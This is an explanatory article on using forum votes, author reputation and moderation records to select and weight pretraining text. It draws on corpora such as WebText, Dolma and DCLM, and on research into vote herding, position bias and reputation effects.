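# Weighting forum and social media text by votes, reputation and moderation history in language model pretraining

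## Reputation signals and the weighting of training text

Reddit, a collection of user-run forums called subreddits, counts the votes on every post and comment. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, also counts votes and keeps a running total of points for each member. Language model developers can use such records, called reputation metadata, to decide which posts a model sees in training and how often. They have done so in a crude form since at least 2019, when OpenAI collected WebText, the training text for GPT-2, from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted.

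### Pretraining and the making of a corpus

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of a language model's training. The model learns to predict each token, a word or part of a word, from the tokens before it in a very large body of text called the corpus. Nothing in this procedure marks a sentence as true or an author as competent. Text that appears more often during training has more influence on the resulting model.

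Most of the raw text for pretraining comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit's regularly updated copy of the web. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) puts it at around 250 billion pages, with three to five billion added each month. Much of that is spam, boilerplate and duplicates. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, describes starting with 252.6 billion documents. Rules about language, length, odd symbols and spam phrases cut them to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, and removing near-copies and repeated passages left 9.7 billion. One classifier then sorted the remaining documents into 24 topics. A quality classifier, a small model that scores documents by how closely they resemble a chosen set of good examples, sorted each topic into 20 tiers. The team then added academic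 papers, code and mathematics and decided how much of each part to use, which gave a training mix of 5.9 trillion tokens.

Builders select documents because compute is limited. A team that has nine trillion tokens but only enough compute to train on six trillion has to leave some out. Builders repeat documents because good text runs short. When the Olmo team wanted 250 billion tokens from a pool of a trillion, it got a better model by repeating the best 5% several times and adding single copies of other documents than by using the top quarter once. However, *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026), which sets out to measure the harm repetition does, cites earlier work in which repeating even a small fraction of the data worsened a model's predictions on unseen text. The Olmo team avoided repeating any one domain more than about four to seven times.

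How much selection matters is in doubt. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered sample eventually outperformed the filtered versions, given enough passes over the data. They project that training on the whole crawl, 240 trillion tokens in the version they used, would overtake training on the output of one standard filter only at about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations, some 2,000 times the figure they give for frontier pretraining. Until training reaches that scale, developers will keep selecting data and will need a criterion for doing so.

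### The records and who makes them

A post's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes. *What Is Reddit?* gives the example of 12 votes up and 4 down, for a score of 8. A post with 8 up and none down has the same score, so the score by itself hides disagreement. Anyone with a Reddit account can start voting soon after a post appears, and can change the vote later. The standard for voting is loose: an upvote means that the user likes the post or at least thinks others should see it. Stack Overflow is stricter, and lets members vote only once they have earned enough points. Its help pages for Stack Internal, its edition for companies, reserve upvotes for posts that are interesting, well researched and useful. Downvotes are for wrong information, poor research or failure to communicate, but the vote itself doesn't show which reason applied.

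Only the member who asked a question can accept an answer, at any time after it arrives. According to Stack Overflow's *What does it mean when an answer is "accepted"?*, acceptance means only that the answer worked for that member personally. Many askers never return to accept an answer, and those who do may not move the mark when a better one appears years later.

Author reputation is the total of points a user accumulates from votes on past posts. Reddit calls it karma and deliberately keeps its relation to votes approximate. According to Reddit's help text, as quoted by Android Authority, karma does not match upvotes one for one. On Stack Overflow, an upvote on a question or answer earns the author 10 points, an accepted answer earns 15, and a downvote subtracts 2, with a ceiling of 200 points a day from votes and edits. Stack Overflow's *What is reputation?* describes the total as a "rough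 measurement" of how far the community trusts someone, and it can be very rough. IEEE Computer Society's *A Question (and an Answer) about Expertise in the Stack Overflow Universe* mentions a single question with nearly 28,000 upvotes, nominally some 280,000 points, though the daily ceiling would spread them over at least 1,400 days. The person who asked it had found a problem that many programmers share, but had not shown an ability to solve it. Unlike the other records, reputation is available as soon as a post appears, before anyone has read it.

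Moderators, who on Reddit are mostly volunteers, remove posts that break the rules of the site or of one forum. A script may remove a post within seconds of publication, or a moderator may remove it days later when a reader complains. A correct answer can be removed for being off topic, because the rules need not concern truth. Posts deleted by the people who wrote them can leave a similar gap in an archive, but these deletions do not reflect the community's judgement. People delete posts out of embarrassment, for privacy, or because they are leaving. *Uncovering the Internet's Hidden Values* (Goyal, Lambert and colleagues, 2026), a study of popular Reddit comments, excluded both removed and deleted comments, partly out of respect for people who had deleted their own.

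Engagement covers counts of likes, shares, replies and views, which the platform logs as people use the site, usually without asking them to judge anything. A like is close to an upvote, but many platforms have no downvote. A reply may be a rebuttal, and a view shows only that the post was displayed.

### Four things a high score can mean

Suppose someone on a home-repair forum asks why the kitchen tap drips and how to stop it. Within a minute, someone answers "Call a plumber." That reply stays at the top of the page all day, where thousands of people see it, and ends up with 180 points. A joke about landlords gets 410. A third member explains how to shut the valve under the sink and change the cartridge, but wrongly blames the drip on high water pressure. The repair works, the asker accepts the answer, and it gets 95 points. A plumber's reply the next day, after the thread has gone quiet,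 gets only 6 points, although it correctly explains that limescale has scored the ceramic discs inside the tap and that a new cartridge will fail the same way unless the owner deals with the hard water.

Nobody cheated in that thread. The plumber's reply is accurate, the repair instructions are useful, the joke is agreeable, and the first reply was widely seen. A dataset builder who keeps only replies above 50 points keeps three of them and loses the plumber's, which has the only correct diagnosis. Being widely seen also multiplies the effect of the other qualities. A post that 10,000 people read and 2% upvote gets 200 votes, twice as many as a post that 100 people read and all upvote.

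Real scores show a similar mixture. Goyal and Lambert's team took 16,000 comments from the top 5% by score in 80 subreddits, half from 2016 and half from 2022, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o name up to three qualities that might explain each comment's votes. Humour turned up in all 80 communities in 2016 and in all but a legal advice forum in 2022. Relatability turned up in 77 and then 75. Accuracy turned up in fewer than a quarter of the communities in 2016, and in at least a quarter but fewer than three quarters in 2022. Two annotators checked 160 of the comments and found 77% of the model's labels for them justified. The team extracted qualities only from high-scoring comments, so the results describe popular comments but don't show what made them popular, and jokes may be just as common in low-scoring ones.

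Some forums have tried to separate two of the meanings of a vote by letting readers vote once on whether a comment deserves attention and again on whether they agree with it. Only the first vote counts towards the author's karma. Most archives of forum text, however, hold a single score for each comment.

### The question stated formally

Let *d* be a document, *x<sub>d</sub>* its text and *r<sub>d</sub>* its reputation metadata. A weight function *w* gives every document a number that is zero or more, and training draws documents with probability

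$$p(d)=\frac{w(d)}{\sum_{d'}w(d')}$$

where the sum runs over the whole pool. A document of weight 4 comes up four times as often as a document of weight 1. Filtering is the case in which *w* can only be 0 or 1, so that a document is either in or out. Weighting allows the values in between and above. (A builder can instead draw documents evenly and multiply each one's loss, the measure of how badly the model predicted it, by *w*(*d*). On average the two methods push the model in the same direction.) Albalak and colleagues divide any scheme of this kind into a utility function, which assigns each document a number, and a selection mechanism, which turns that number into a decision about whether to include the document and how many times.

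In most current corpora, *w* depends on a document's text, topic and source. One upsampling curve in *Olmo 3* gives weight 0 to the bottom 40% of documents by classifier score and weight 7 to the top 5%. The classifier reads only *x<sub>d</sub>*, although its examples of good writing include ELI5, a collection of answers from a Reddit forum, so Reddit's habits still influence the scores. *K2-V2* (2025), the report on another open model, weights web documents by how many duplicates of each were found. The weight is 3 for two to five duplicates and rises in steps to 10 for more than a thousand. The report calls duplication an indirect indicator of quality, and the team chose the weights by rule of thumb and small trials. A duplicate count is hardly a vote, but it records what happened to a document after it was written, which no classifier could infer from the text.

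The dispute is whether *w* should depend on *r<sub>d</sub>* as well. Write *V*(*d*) for whatever the builder wants more of, correctness for instance. Votes can improve the estimate of *V* only where

$$\mathbb{E}[V\mid x_d,r_d]\neq\mathbb{E}[V\mid x_d]$$

that is, where someone who has read the post would still change their estimate of its worth on learning its score. If a good classifier can already get everything relevant from the wording, the votes contribute nothing except a pull towards whatever else voters happen to like. So the size of that gap matters a great deal, and it probably differs from one forum to the next.

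### The case for and the case against

The first argument for using these records is cost. No builder can pay people to judge billions of documents, but users of these sites have already judged many for free, often with knowledge that a classifier lacks. A programmer who upvotes a fix may have run it, while a classifier is limited to the wording, and a confident false answer can read exactly like a true one. The experiments of Mohri and colleagues lend this argument some support, though at first they look like evidence against any selection. Their larger models coped well with random strings in the training data and even gained from documents whose words were shuffled. But they expect that a model trained often enough on "The capital of France is Copenhagen" will learn it. On that view, the harmful documents are those that look fine but are wrong, and a knowledgeable reader's downvote could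 help a builder find them. Mohri and colleagues also think such documents are rare. In a brief check on four exam subjects, pages that supported the right answer outnumbered pages that contradicted it by at least ten to one. But two of those subjects were religion and astronomy, where false claims may be less common than in the average argument about diet or money.

The argument against weighting text by votes is that people vote for what pleases them, not for what would make good training data. In most of the subreddits that Goyal and colleagues examined, supportive and polite comments were less likely than others to score highly. GPT-4o classified 135 of the study's 16,000 popular comments as unworthy of an upvote, most often because they were offensive or derogatory. Votes are also easy to distort, because people buy them, automate them, and follow the votes they can already see, a tendency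 called herding. A score is also meaningful only within the community that produced it. The subreddits in the study ranged from about 96,000 subscribers to 66.6 million, so the researchers had to set a separate threshold for a "high" score in each one. A builder who applied a single cut-off across Reddit would mostly select text from large forums. Filtering by votes can also skew subject matter. The GPT-2 corpus gave equal weight to every page that passed its upvote test, but it still over-represented topics popular on Reddit, especially news, as Held points out in *Data, Data, and Data*, a Stanford lecture on training corpora.

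## How existing corpora have used votes and moderation records

### Votes on links

GPT-2's corpus over-represented topics popular on Reddit because Reddit users had, in effect, chosen the pages. OpenAI needed about 40 gigabytes of good text, and Common Crawl was too unreliable, so it used pages linked on Reddit. According to *WebText Background*, an account from the later OpenWebText2 project, which imitated the corpus, OpenAI collected the links from all Reddit submissions (the posts that open a discussion) up to December 2017 that had a score of at least 3. It then removed duplicate URLs and Wikipedia pages, since it already had Wikipedia as a separate dataset. Final cleaning, whose rules OpenAI did not disclose, removed duplicate text and pages that were not in English.

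In this scheme, people vote on the submission rather than the linked page. They may upvote a headline without opening the article, or upvote a link because they enjoy the argument in the comments. The page may also have changed between the vote and the download. Even a good page was left out if no Reddit user had shared it. Since a score of 3 is a low threshold, this requirement may well have excluded more pages than the votes did.

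OpenAI released neither WebText nor its code, so Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen built an open substitute called OpenWebTextCorpus. OpenAI had not disclosed its cleaning rules, so they wrote their own. They looked for near-copies by comparing five-token sequences across documents, and they removed documents shorter than 128 tokens. This left 8,013,769 documents, or 40 gigabytes of text.

OpenWebText2 extended the collection to Reddit submissions from 2005 to April 2020 and to pages in every language. It comes in two versions. The larger one, which excludes only duplicate URLs, has 69,547,149 documents and 193.89 gigabytes of text. The smaller one was limited to pages with a combined Reddit score of at least 3 and then stripped of near-copies, which left 17,103,059 documents and 65.86 gigabytes. It has about a quarter of the documents but a third of the text, because its pages are longer on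 average (roughly 3,900 bytes against 2,800). The published totals don't show how many pages were removed for low scores and how many as near-copies.

Because the score is combined, points from separate submissions of the same page are added together. OpenWebText2's *Dataset Replication* lists the fields saved with the text, including the submissions that linked to each page and the subreddits where they appeared. A corpus builder can therefore apply a different threshold to the larger version, or limit how many pages come from the big news subreddits.

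### Votes on posts and comments

Dolma, an open corpus of about three trillion tokens from the Allen Institute for AI, includes the Reddit discussions themselves. Its Reddit portion contains about 377 million documents written between December 2005 and March 2023 (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) and supplies just under 3% of the corpus's tokens.

The team first had to decide what counted as a document. It trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on three layouts: every submission and comment on its own, the comments of a thread joined into a dialogue, and whole threads with the submission at the top. Separate posts gave the best results, and the team suspects that the formatting it had to add when joining posts did some harm. Separate posts also make it easier to filter by votes, since each comment has its own score. But this layout separates an answer from its question and from any reply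 that corrected it.

Next, the team dropped comments under 500 characters, submissions under 400, and anything over 40,000. The minimum was lower for submissions because they looked better when people read a sample. The team then removed every comment with a score below 3.

Soldaini and colleagues justify that threshold on the grounds that low scores are more common among comments deep in a thread and among comments likely to set off emotionally charged exchanges. Neither reason has much to do with accuracy. They also cite WebText and its open imitation as precedents for using votes, but the precedent is loose because OpenAI applied its threshold to submissions to choose pages from elsewhere on the web, while Dolma applies it to comments to choose the comments themselves.

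The thread about the dripping tap shows how little such a rule may do. "Call a plumber" has 180 points but is only three words long, so it fails the minimum length of 500 characters, or about 85 words. The joke about landlords also fails unless it is that long. The plumber's late reply, which has the correct diagnosis and 6 points, clears the vote threshold and stays in if it is long enough. In that thread, the vote threshold removes nothing, and only the length limit affects which comments are kept. A threshold of 3 probably removes only comments that hardly anyone voted on and comments that drew downvotes.

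Moderation records have a much harsher effect. Dolma leaves out posts that were removed by moderators, deleted by their authors or labelled "over 18" by their authors. It also leaves out everything from 26,123 banned or adult subreddits, however many upvotes a comment has. The team compiled that list by merging several existing lists of banned subreddits and adding any subreddit in which more than 10% of posts carried an adult tag. In a subreddit just over that threshold, nearly 90% of the excluded posts have no adult tag. Any bias in the moderators' decisions also carries over into the corpus.

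Dolma filters its code partly by another popularity count, the stars that GitHub users give to software projects they like or want to find again. The team borrowed a set of rules from StarCoder, an earlier code model. One rule drops projects with few or no stars, and others drop web pages that are mostly markup and files with too few or too many comments. Adding the whole set to an existing set of rules improved the trained models, both at predicting code and on the team's general tests. But the team added the star rule along with the others, so the result is only weak evidence about the effect of filtering by stars.

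The same institute used votes more strictly in midtraining OLMo 2, a later model family. Midtraining is a short stage after the main run in which developers concentrate their best data. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for working out whether a given text was in a model's training data, reports that the developers started with a September 30, 2024 copy of Stack Exchange, the network of question-and-answer sites that includes Stack Overflow. They kept only question-answer pairs with an accepted answer, at least 3 votes on the question and at least 5 on the answer.

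This filter is better designed than Dolma's because it keeps the question with the answer and requires approval from both the asker and other readers. It still works poorly for the quieter sites in the network, where a sound answer to an obscure question may never get five votes.

grassfdn's *UpVoteWeb* leaves the choice of threshold to whoever uses it. It is a collection of Reddit posts and comments from 2024, prepared for pretraining, and each entry carries its score, date, subreddit, author's username and a pointer to the post it replies to. Despite the name, its listed processing steps include no minimum score. They do use a moderation record, since the makers excluded material that Reddit had tagged as adult. With the scores still attached, a builder can copy Dolma's threshold, or rank comments within each subreddit, or give high-scoring comments more weight without dropping the others.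 A corpus that arrives already filtered and stripped of its scores allows none of this.

### From one forum to the rest of the web

Most web pages have no votes, but developers can still apply voters' preferences to them by training a classifier on text that people voted for.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM* (DCLM), built a testbed in which researchers compete to select the best training set from 240 trillion tokens of Common Crawl. To select their own training set, they trained a quality classifier on about 400,000 documents. Half were examples of good text, taken from OpenHermes 2.5, a collection of instructions and responses, and from high-scoring posts on r/ExplainLikeImFive (ELI5), a subreddit where people ask for simple explanations. The other half were a random sample of web pages that had passed basic cleaning. The team also tried using OpenWebText2, a collection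 of pages linked from upvoted Reddit posts, as the good examples, but models trained on the pages that classifier selected did worse.

The classifier uses fastText, a fast and very simple method. It breaks a document into single words and pairs of neighbouring words. Call these pieces *g*<sub>1</sub> to *g*<sub>n</sub>. Training gives each piece a number *a*(*g*), which is positive if the piece is typical of the good examples and negative if it is typical of the random pages. The document's score is

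$$s(x)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a(g_i)\right)$$

where σ squeezes the average into the range from 0 to 1. The result is an estimate of the probability that the document came from the good half of the examples. Apart from adjacent pairs, word order makes no difference, and the classifier has no means of checking a fact.

A small newspaper's online report on a burst water main would pass DCLM's early filters but be removed by its fastText filter. After the DCLM software strips the menus and advertisements from the page saved by Common Crawl, the article passes the basic rules because it is in English, long enough and free of spam phrases. Nobody has copied it, so deduplication doesn't remove it. fastText then breaks the text into pieces, including word pairs. Pairs such as "officials said" and "on Tuesday" are common across the web but rare in explanations of why the sky is blue,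 so they lower the article's average. The article has few of the phrases that would raise it, such as "the reason is" or "imagine you have". Li and colleagues keep only the top 10% of documents, so the article's low score excludes it. A plumbing company's chatty page on why pipes burst in winter, addressed to "you", could easily get in, even if its explanation is wrong.

The water-main article is invented, but the pattern seems to be real. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) describes a classifier trained on the same kinds of examples and examines the documents it scored highest and lowest. Some documents given a 0% probability of being good were well written. The random web sample contains plenty of decent articles, and the researchers suspect that the classifier had learned to treat the news format as a sign of low quality.

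Votes determine which ELI5 posts serve as the classifier's positive examples, but its negative examples are random web pages, not low-scoring ELI5 posts. It therefore learns to distinguish popular explanations from random web pages, and most of that difference has to do with explanation and very little with popularity. A random selection of ELI5 posts might produce nearly the same classifier. Training a second classifier with low-scoring ELI5 posts as the positive examples, then comparing the pages each classifier selects, would test this. If the two selections were almost identical, the classifier would be favoring ELI5's subject matter and tone, and votes would have little influence beyond their role in shaping the subreddit.

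In either case, a narrow set of examples has wide effects. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, found that the DCLM classifier discards too much text about programming. Models trained on its selection were worse at code than models trained on documents picked for being unlike those already chosen. This is roughly what one would expect, since neither ELI5 posts nor general instructions contain much of the kind of writing found in software documentation.

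### What corpora of 2025 and 2026 still use

Open corpora, at least, seem to have stopped selecting pages by their votes on Reddit. Dolma 3, the pretraining mix for *Olmo 3*, includes no collection of upvoted links.

It also has no Reddit portion, so the Allen Institute has dropped from pretraining the source for which it wrote the rules about 3 votes and 26,123 subreddits. The list of midtraining sources has no entry for Stack Exchange either. The team says it reserves small sources and question-and-answer data for midtraining because small sources make little difference among trillions of tokens and question-and-answer data can distort the results of data experiments.

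Reddit text returns in midtraining as multiple-choice questions. The team had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini rewrite submissions and their comments from academic subreddits into questions in seven formats. This dataset, Reddit-to-Flashcards, supplies 5.9 billion of the roughly 100 billion midtraining tokens. In a trial, a model trained on equal parts flashcards and web text scored 3 points higher on MMLU, a standard multiple-choice exam, than a model trained on web text alone. The team describes selecting text by the subject of the subreddit, and whatever votes a comment received, the model trains only on GPT-4o mini's rewrite of it.

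Other developers have reused this material. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes a model made by averaging the weights from three versions of a midtraining run, all based on the Olmo 3 midtraining mix. Anyone who reuses a published mix also adopts the earlier team's choices about Reddit.

Olmo 3 still uses votes indirectly, through a classifier. It follows the DCLM recipe of ELI5 and OpenHermes 2.5 but adds two collections of chatbot conversations, UltraChat and WildChat, which presumably shrinks Reddit's share of the good examples. In DCLM, Li and colleagues used the classifier's scores only to keep or drop a page, whereas Olmo 3 also uses them to set how often a page is repeated.

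Ma and colleagues describe the original DCLM classifier as widely used for filtering Common Crawl. *Beyond a Single Extractor* (2026), a study of how to extract text from web pages, used it to cut a collection of pages containing code blocks down to 55 billion tokens. That is a slightly odd choice given what Ma and colleagues found about code, although the classifier only had to rank code pages against each other. *Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) scores pages with ten classifiers, including DCLM's, and takes the median score for each website, so the scores are used to assess whole sites as well as single pages.

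Six of the ten classifiers in that study aim to measure quality, including DCLM's. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) adopts Olmo 3's scheme of twenty quality tiers with repetition but replaces the classifier. On general web text, the new classifier was 1.35 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's. So by late 2026, DCLM's classifier was both in use and a baseline for new classifiers.

The examples in this section come from developers who publish their methods. Soldaini and colleagues complained in 2024 that makers of proprietary models disclose little or nothing about their data, sometimes not even its size. A closed lab could be weighting Reddit comments by score, and outsiders could not tell.

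### Who can obtain the records

Dolma's Reddit text came from Pushshift, a service that collected Reddit posts and comments and offered them for bulk download. CDSC's *Utilities for Reddit Data Science*, the notes to a set of research software, states that Pushshift's file archive has been gone since 2023, when Reddit cut off outside access to its application programming interface (API), the channel through which programs request data from the site. The maintainers removed the download scripts from their software and now point users to torrents, which are files that users share directly with one another, and to a successor project called ArcticShift.

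Old Reddit records still circulate in archives and filtered collections. *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers* (2026) uses a torrent archive that covers 40,000 subreddits from June 2005 to December 2024. KaraKaraWitch's *OKReddit* is a filtered collection of 6.5 tebibytes covering 2005 to 2023. The publisher of UpVoteWeb, which belongs to a network that gathers public web data, scraped the dataset's 2024 posts.

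Researchers who use Reddit's official channels get much less. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a comparison of human and AI advice, used a trial version of Reddit's API for academics. The API provided no posts later than April 2024, but it did include scores, which the researchers used to pick the top comment and a merely good one from each thread.

*Evaluating Monolingual and Multilingual Large Language Models for Greek Question Answering* (2026) used the ordinary API, which returned about 200 posts per search. To collect thousands, the researchers searched for 120 Greek keywords repeatedly under different sort orders, such as "top", "hot", "most comments" and "new". "Top" and "hot" favour posts that are already popular, and "most comments" favours posts that drew many replies. A dataset collected this way leans towards popular posts even before its builder applies any threshold.

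Companies can pay for access instead. In 2024 Reddit and Stack Overflow each made agreements with Google and OpenAI, and Reddit's cover its data API. Reddit's ordinary API returns a post's score along with its text, and Stack Overflow's returns votes, accepted-answer marks and the author's reputation. If the licensed feeds contain the same fields, Google and OpenAI can weight text by fresher and more complete records than any open project can get. That doesn't show that they do, and a company might want the feed mainly so that its chatbot can quote recent discussions.

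Stack Exchange's records have been easier to obtain than Reddit's. The September 2024 copy used in OLMo 2 included votes and accepted answers, so the developers could set three conditions at once. Open projects that want to experiment with votes may do better to start with Stack Exchange.

### The privacy cost of author records

A vote count on a single comment reveals almost nothing about who wrote it, but calculating an author's reputation requires linking that person's posts. UpVoteWeb masks email and IP addresses but keeps usernames, dates and links to the original threads. If someone mentions an illness in one subreddit, an employer in another and a small town in a third, each post may be harmless alone, but a stranger who connects them by username might work out who the person is. Replacing the username with a random code doesn't help much, because the code still links the posts.

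Soldaini and colleagues cite evidence that language models can reproduce personal details from their training data, and they were stricter with Reddit than with the web. If a web page contained a few email addresses or phone numbers, they masked them, but they dropped Reddit posts that contained a few. They also promised tools for people who want their data removed. Removal is harder with the torrents, because nobody can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. A post that its author has deleted may still be in the file with the username attached.

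A corpus builder who wants to use reputation can reduce the privacy risk by calculating each author's total, labeling each post with only a rough level such as "high" or "low", and deleting the usernames before anyone trains on the text or publishes it. Finer levels make it easier for people who read or download the corpus to identify authors, since an exact total such as 48,213 points identifies an account almost as surely as its name. The builder also still has to hold the full linked records while calculating the totals.

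## How a post comes by its score

Once a builder has obtained the votes and protected the people behind them, the next problem is what the numbers measure. Roughly, a comment's score is

$$S=N\,a\,(u-d)$$

where *N* is the number of people who open the thread after the comment appears, *a* is the share of them who read the comment, and *u* and *d* are the shares of those readers who vote it up and down. The wording mainly affects *u* and *d*. The hour of posting affects *N*, and the comment's place on the page affects *a*. The author's name and the score already on display can also sway *u* and *d*, whatever the comment says. These terms influence one another. Many sites sort comments by score, so an upvote moves a comment up the page, where more people read it and vote on it.

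*Talking to the crowd* (Jaech, Zayats and colleagues, 2015) reports that slightly more than half of Reddit comments have exactly one point, the author's own, and only 5% have less. So among the comments that fall below Dolma's threshold of 3, those that nobody voted on outnumber those that readers voted down by about ten to one. In *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments*, Glenski and Weninger (2016) followed 93,019 submissions for four days. At least half ended with 2 points or fewer, too few for OpenAI to have collected their links for GPT-2.

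### Early arrival and a place near the top

Being early helps even when every comment is equally good. Take four equally good replies, one posted at midnight and the others at six-hour intervals after it. Voters arrive at a steady rate all day, and each upvotes one reply at random from those already on the page. The first reply gets all the votes in the first quarter of the day, half in the second, a third in the third and a quarter in the last, so its share of the day's votes is

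$$\frac14\left(1+\frac12+\frac13+\frac14\right)\approx 0.52$$

The last reply gets a quarter of the votes for a quarter of the day, or about 6%.

*Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024), a study of mental health forums on Reddit, compares real threads with a simulation built on the same assumptions. The real votes favoured early comments more than the simulated ones did, so early comments had some advantage besides the extra time. That advantage may have come from position, since a comment that already has a few votes appears above newer ones when most readers arrive. Early commenters may also know more. *The Myopia of Crowds* (Burghardt, Alsina and colleagues, 2016) cites earlier research in which the first answers on Stack Overflow tended to come from members with higher reputations.

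Luck is easier to see with links, because people submit the same link more than once. *Quantifying Voter Biases in Online Platforms* (Dev, Karahalios and Sundaram, 2019) cites Gilbert's finding that Reddit users overlooked 52% of the most popular links the first time someone submitted them. The linked pages were the same each time, so something other than their content made the difference. A link that was submitted only once had no second chance to be noticed. The paper also cites a study in which most Reddit users voted on articles without reading them.

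Burghardt and colleagues studied what voters respond to, using records of about 23 million votes from 250 Stack Exchange communities. They calculated the attributes of each answer just before someone voted, then used regression to see which attributes predicted the choice. The best predictors were an answer's position on the page and its share of all the words in the thread. The top answer may have deserved its position, since Stack Exchange lists answers from the highest score to the lowest. Absolute length had, if anything, a slight negative effect, so long answers seem to have gained votes by taking up more of the screen than their neighbours, not by being thorough.

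Both associations grew stronger as the number of answers rose from two to twenty. The obvious explanation is that few people read fifteen answers before voting. People who vote late, when a question already has many answers, may also be less careful voters. Burghardt and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot fully separate these habits from the quality of the answers using observational data. Either way, votes are least trustworthy on popular questions with many answers, where scores also look most impressive.

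The acceptance mark attracts votes too. Voters were more likely to choose an answer after the asker had accepted it than before, and this difference also tended to grow with the number of answers. Askers relied on position and screen space even more than voters did. This weakens the filter that the Allen Institute used for OLMo 2, which required an accepted answer with at least five votes, because some of the voters may have followed the asker, who may simply have accepted the top answer.

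### Votes that follow votes

A comment with many early votes may collect more because readers copy each other or because the comment is good. Ordinary voting records can't easily separate the two, so Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013), in *Social Influence Bias*, assigned early votes at random on an unnamed news site that resembled Reddit. Over five months they gave 101,281 comments either a false upvote or a false downvote and compared them with comments they had left alone.

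A false upvote made the next viewer 32% more likely to upvote the comment, and final ratings ended up 25% higher on average. False downvotes had no such lasting effect, because the further downvotes they drew were cancelled out over time by upvotes from people who apparently thought the rating unfair. According to MIT News, comments on politics, business, and culture and society showed herding, while those on economics, IT, fun and general news did not. Nobody has a good explanation for this difference. Duncan Watts, who researches social influence, suggested that the correction of downvotes might reflect a generally positive mood on that site.

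Taylor explains in the *Science* paper on social influence bias that the false votes increased turnout, which could have produced the effect by itself because most people vote up. But the team also tracked the same users over time and found that the false votes changed the proportion of upvotes they gave. There was little sign that a different kind of person had turned up to vote, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

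Glenski and Weninger ran a similar experiment on Reddit between September 2013 and January 2014. Every two minutes their program picked a new submission and, after a random delay of up to an hour, upvoted it, downvoted it or left it alone. A second program did the same with about 96,000 comments from fast-rising threads. Four days later they recorded the final scores and subtracted their own votes.

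One upvote raised the average final score of submissions by 11.02%, and one downvote lowered it by 5.15%. An upvoted submission was also 24.6% more likely to reach 2,000 points. For comments, an upvote did not significantly raise the average score, although tests that compared whole distributions did detect a difference. A downvote lowered the average comment score by 37.4%.

Reddit users, unlike users of the other site, did not correct false downvotes, possibly because the two sites ordered comments differently. According to Glenski and Weninger, the site in the earlier experiment ordered comments by time alone, so a falsely downvoted comment kept its place, where other readers could find it and correct its score. Reddit moves such a comment down the page and by default displays only the top 200 in a thread, so in a long thread a single early downvote may have hidden the comment from people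 who would have corrected its score. Glenski and Weninger suspect this happened but did not record each comment's position.

A more recent experiment found no herding. In *Good Question!*, Wachs, Röseler and colleagues (2026) gave one or two upvotes to randomly chosen new questions on Stack Overflow and compared them with untouched questions, 22,856 in all. Over four weeks, the upvoted questions drew more views and were 8.9 percentage points more likely to gain an answer, but they drew no extra votes from other users. However, the average untreated question gained only 0.07 points in that time, so a 25% rise would be less than 0.02 of a point, which the experiment could easily have missed. The experiment does show that extra attention need not lead to extra votes, at least on a site where people seek programming help.

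How much this matters depends on how the builder uses the scores. Glenski and Weninger found that the votes they cast made the most difference among submissions and comments that ended up with high scores. Herding is therefore a problem for a builder who gives a comment with 2,000 points far more weight than one with 200, but it hardly affects a builder who only requires 3 points. With a threshold that low, though, one stray vote can decide whether a comment gets in, because so many comments finish just below it.

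On sites that sort by votes, answers with more early votes also appear higher on the page, so a simple regression may attribute the effect of one to the other. Dev and colleagues tried to separate the two effects on three Stack Exchange sites (English, mathematics and the computing site Super User) by using the time and order in which answers arrived. They argue that arriving second affects an answer's early votes and its place on the page but should not otherwise influence its later votes. With this method, they estimated that position mattered up to 1.9 times as much as an ordinary regression suggested, and early votes only about half as much. The assumption may not hold, because someone who answers late can read the earlier answers and improve on them. But the result is consistent with an experiment they cite with paid online workers, in which displayed votes affected an item's popularity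 about half as much as position or content did.

### The author's name

Well-known authors get more votes, but they may also write better answers. To separate ability from fame, Dev and colleagues looked for differences in reputation that came from luck. For example, if one of two equally good mathematicians happens to answer a few questions that thousands of people later look up, that one will have more points and badges. The researchers therefore used the popularity of the questions an author had already answered to predict the author's reputation, and then tested whether the predicted reputation raised the votes on the next answer.

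The points total had little effect. Gold badges, which are rare and appear beside the author's name, had a large effect, 1.6 to 2.2 times the estimate from an ordinary regression. Silver badges had a moderate effect and bronze badges a small one. The method again relies on an untestable assumption, because an author who is good at picking popular questions may also be good at writing popular answers. Burghardt and colleagues found that the answerer's reputation played little part in voting, but they studied points, not badges, so the two studies may well agree.

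On Reddit, where few people recognise a username, reputation seems to count for even less. Jaech and colleagues gave each author a k-index, which is 20 for someone who has written 20 comments with at least 20 points each. The participant with the highest k-index wrote the top comment in only 0.3% of threads in r/politics and 9.3% in r/AskScience, the highest figure among the six subreddits. A participant picked at random would have written the top comment in AskScience about as often, since the threads there averaged about nine comments. But information about the author helped predict scores more in AskScience than in the other subreddits. That information included the labels that some subreddits place beside usernames after a brief check by moderators.

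### How much of a score the text can predict

Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, separated the votes a post received from the votes its wording would lead one to expect. They had 42 million comments and about 140 million votes from four sites: CNN, the political site Breitbart, the gaming site IGN and the Korean entertainment site Allkpop. For a post with *U* upvotes and *D* downvotes, they calculated the share of upvotes

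$$p=\frac{U}{U+D}$$

which largely removes the size of the audience. They then trained a model on half the posts to predict that share from pairs of neighbouring words and nothing else. Its prediction for a post in the other half is *q*, and the gap *p* − *q* is their estimate of the community's bias for or against the author.

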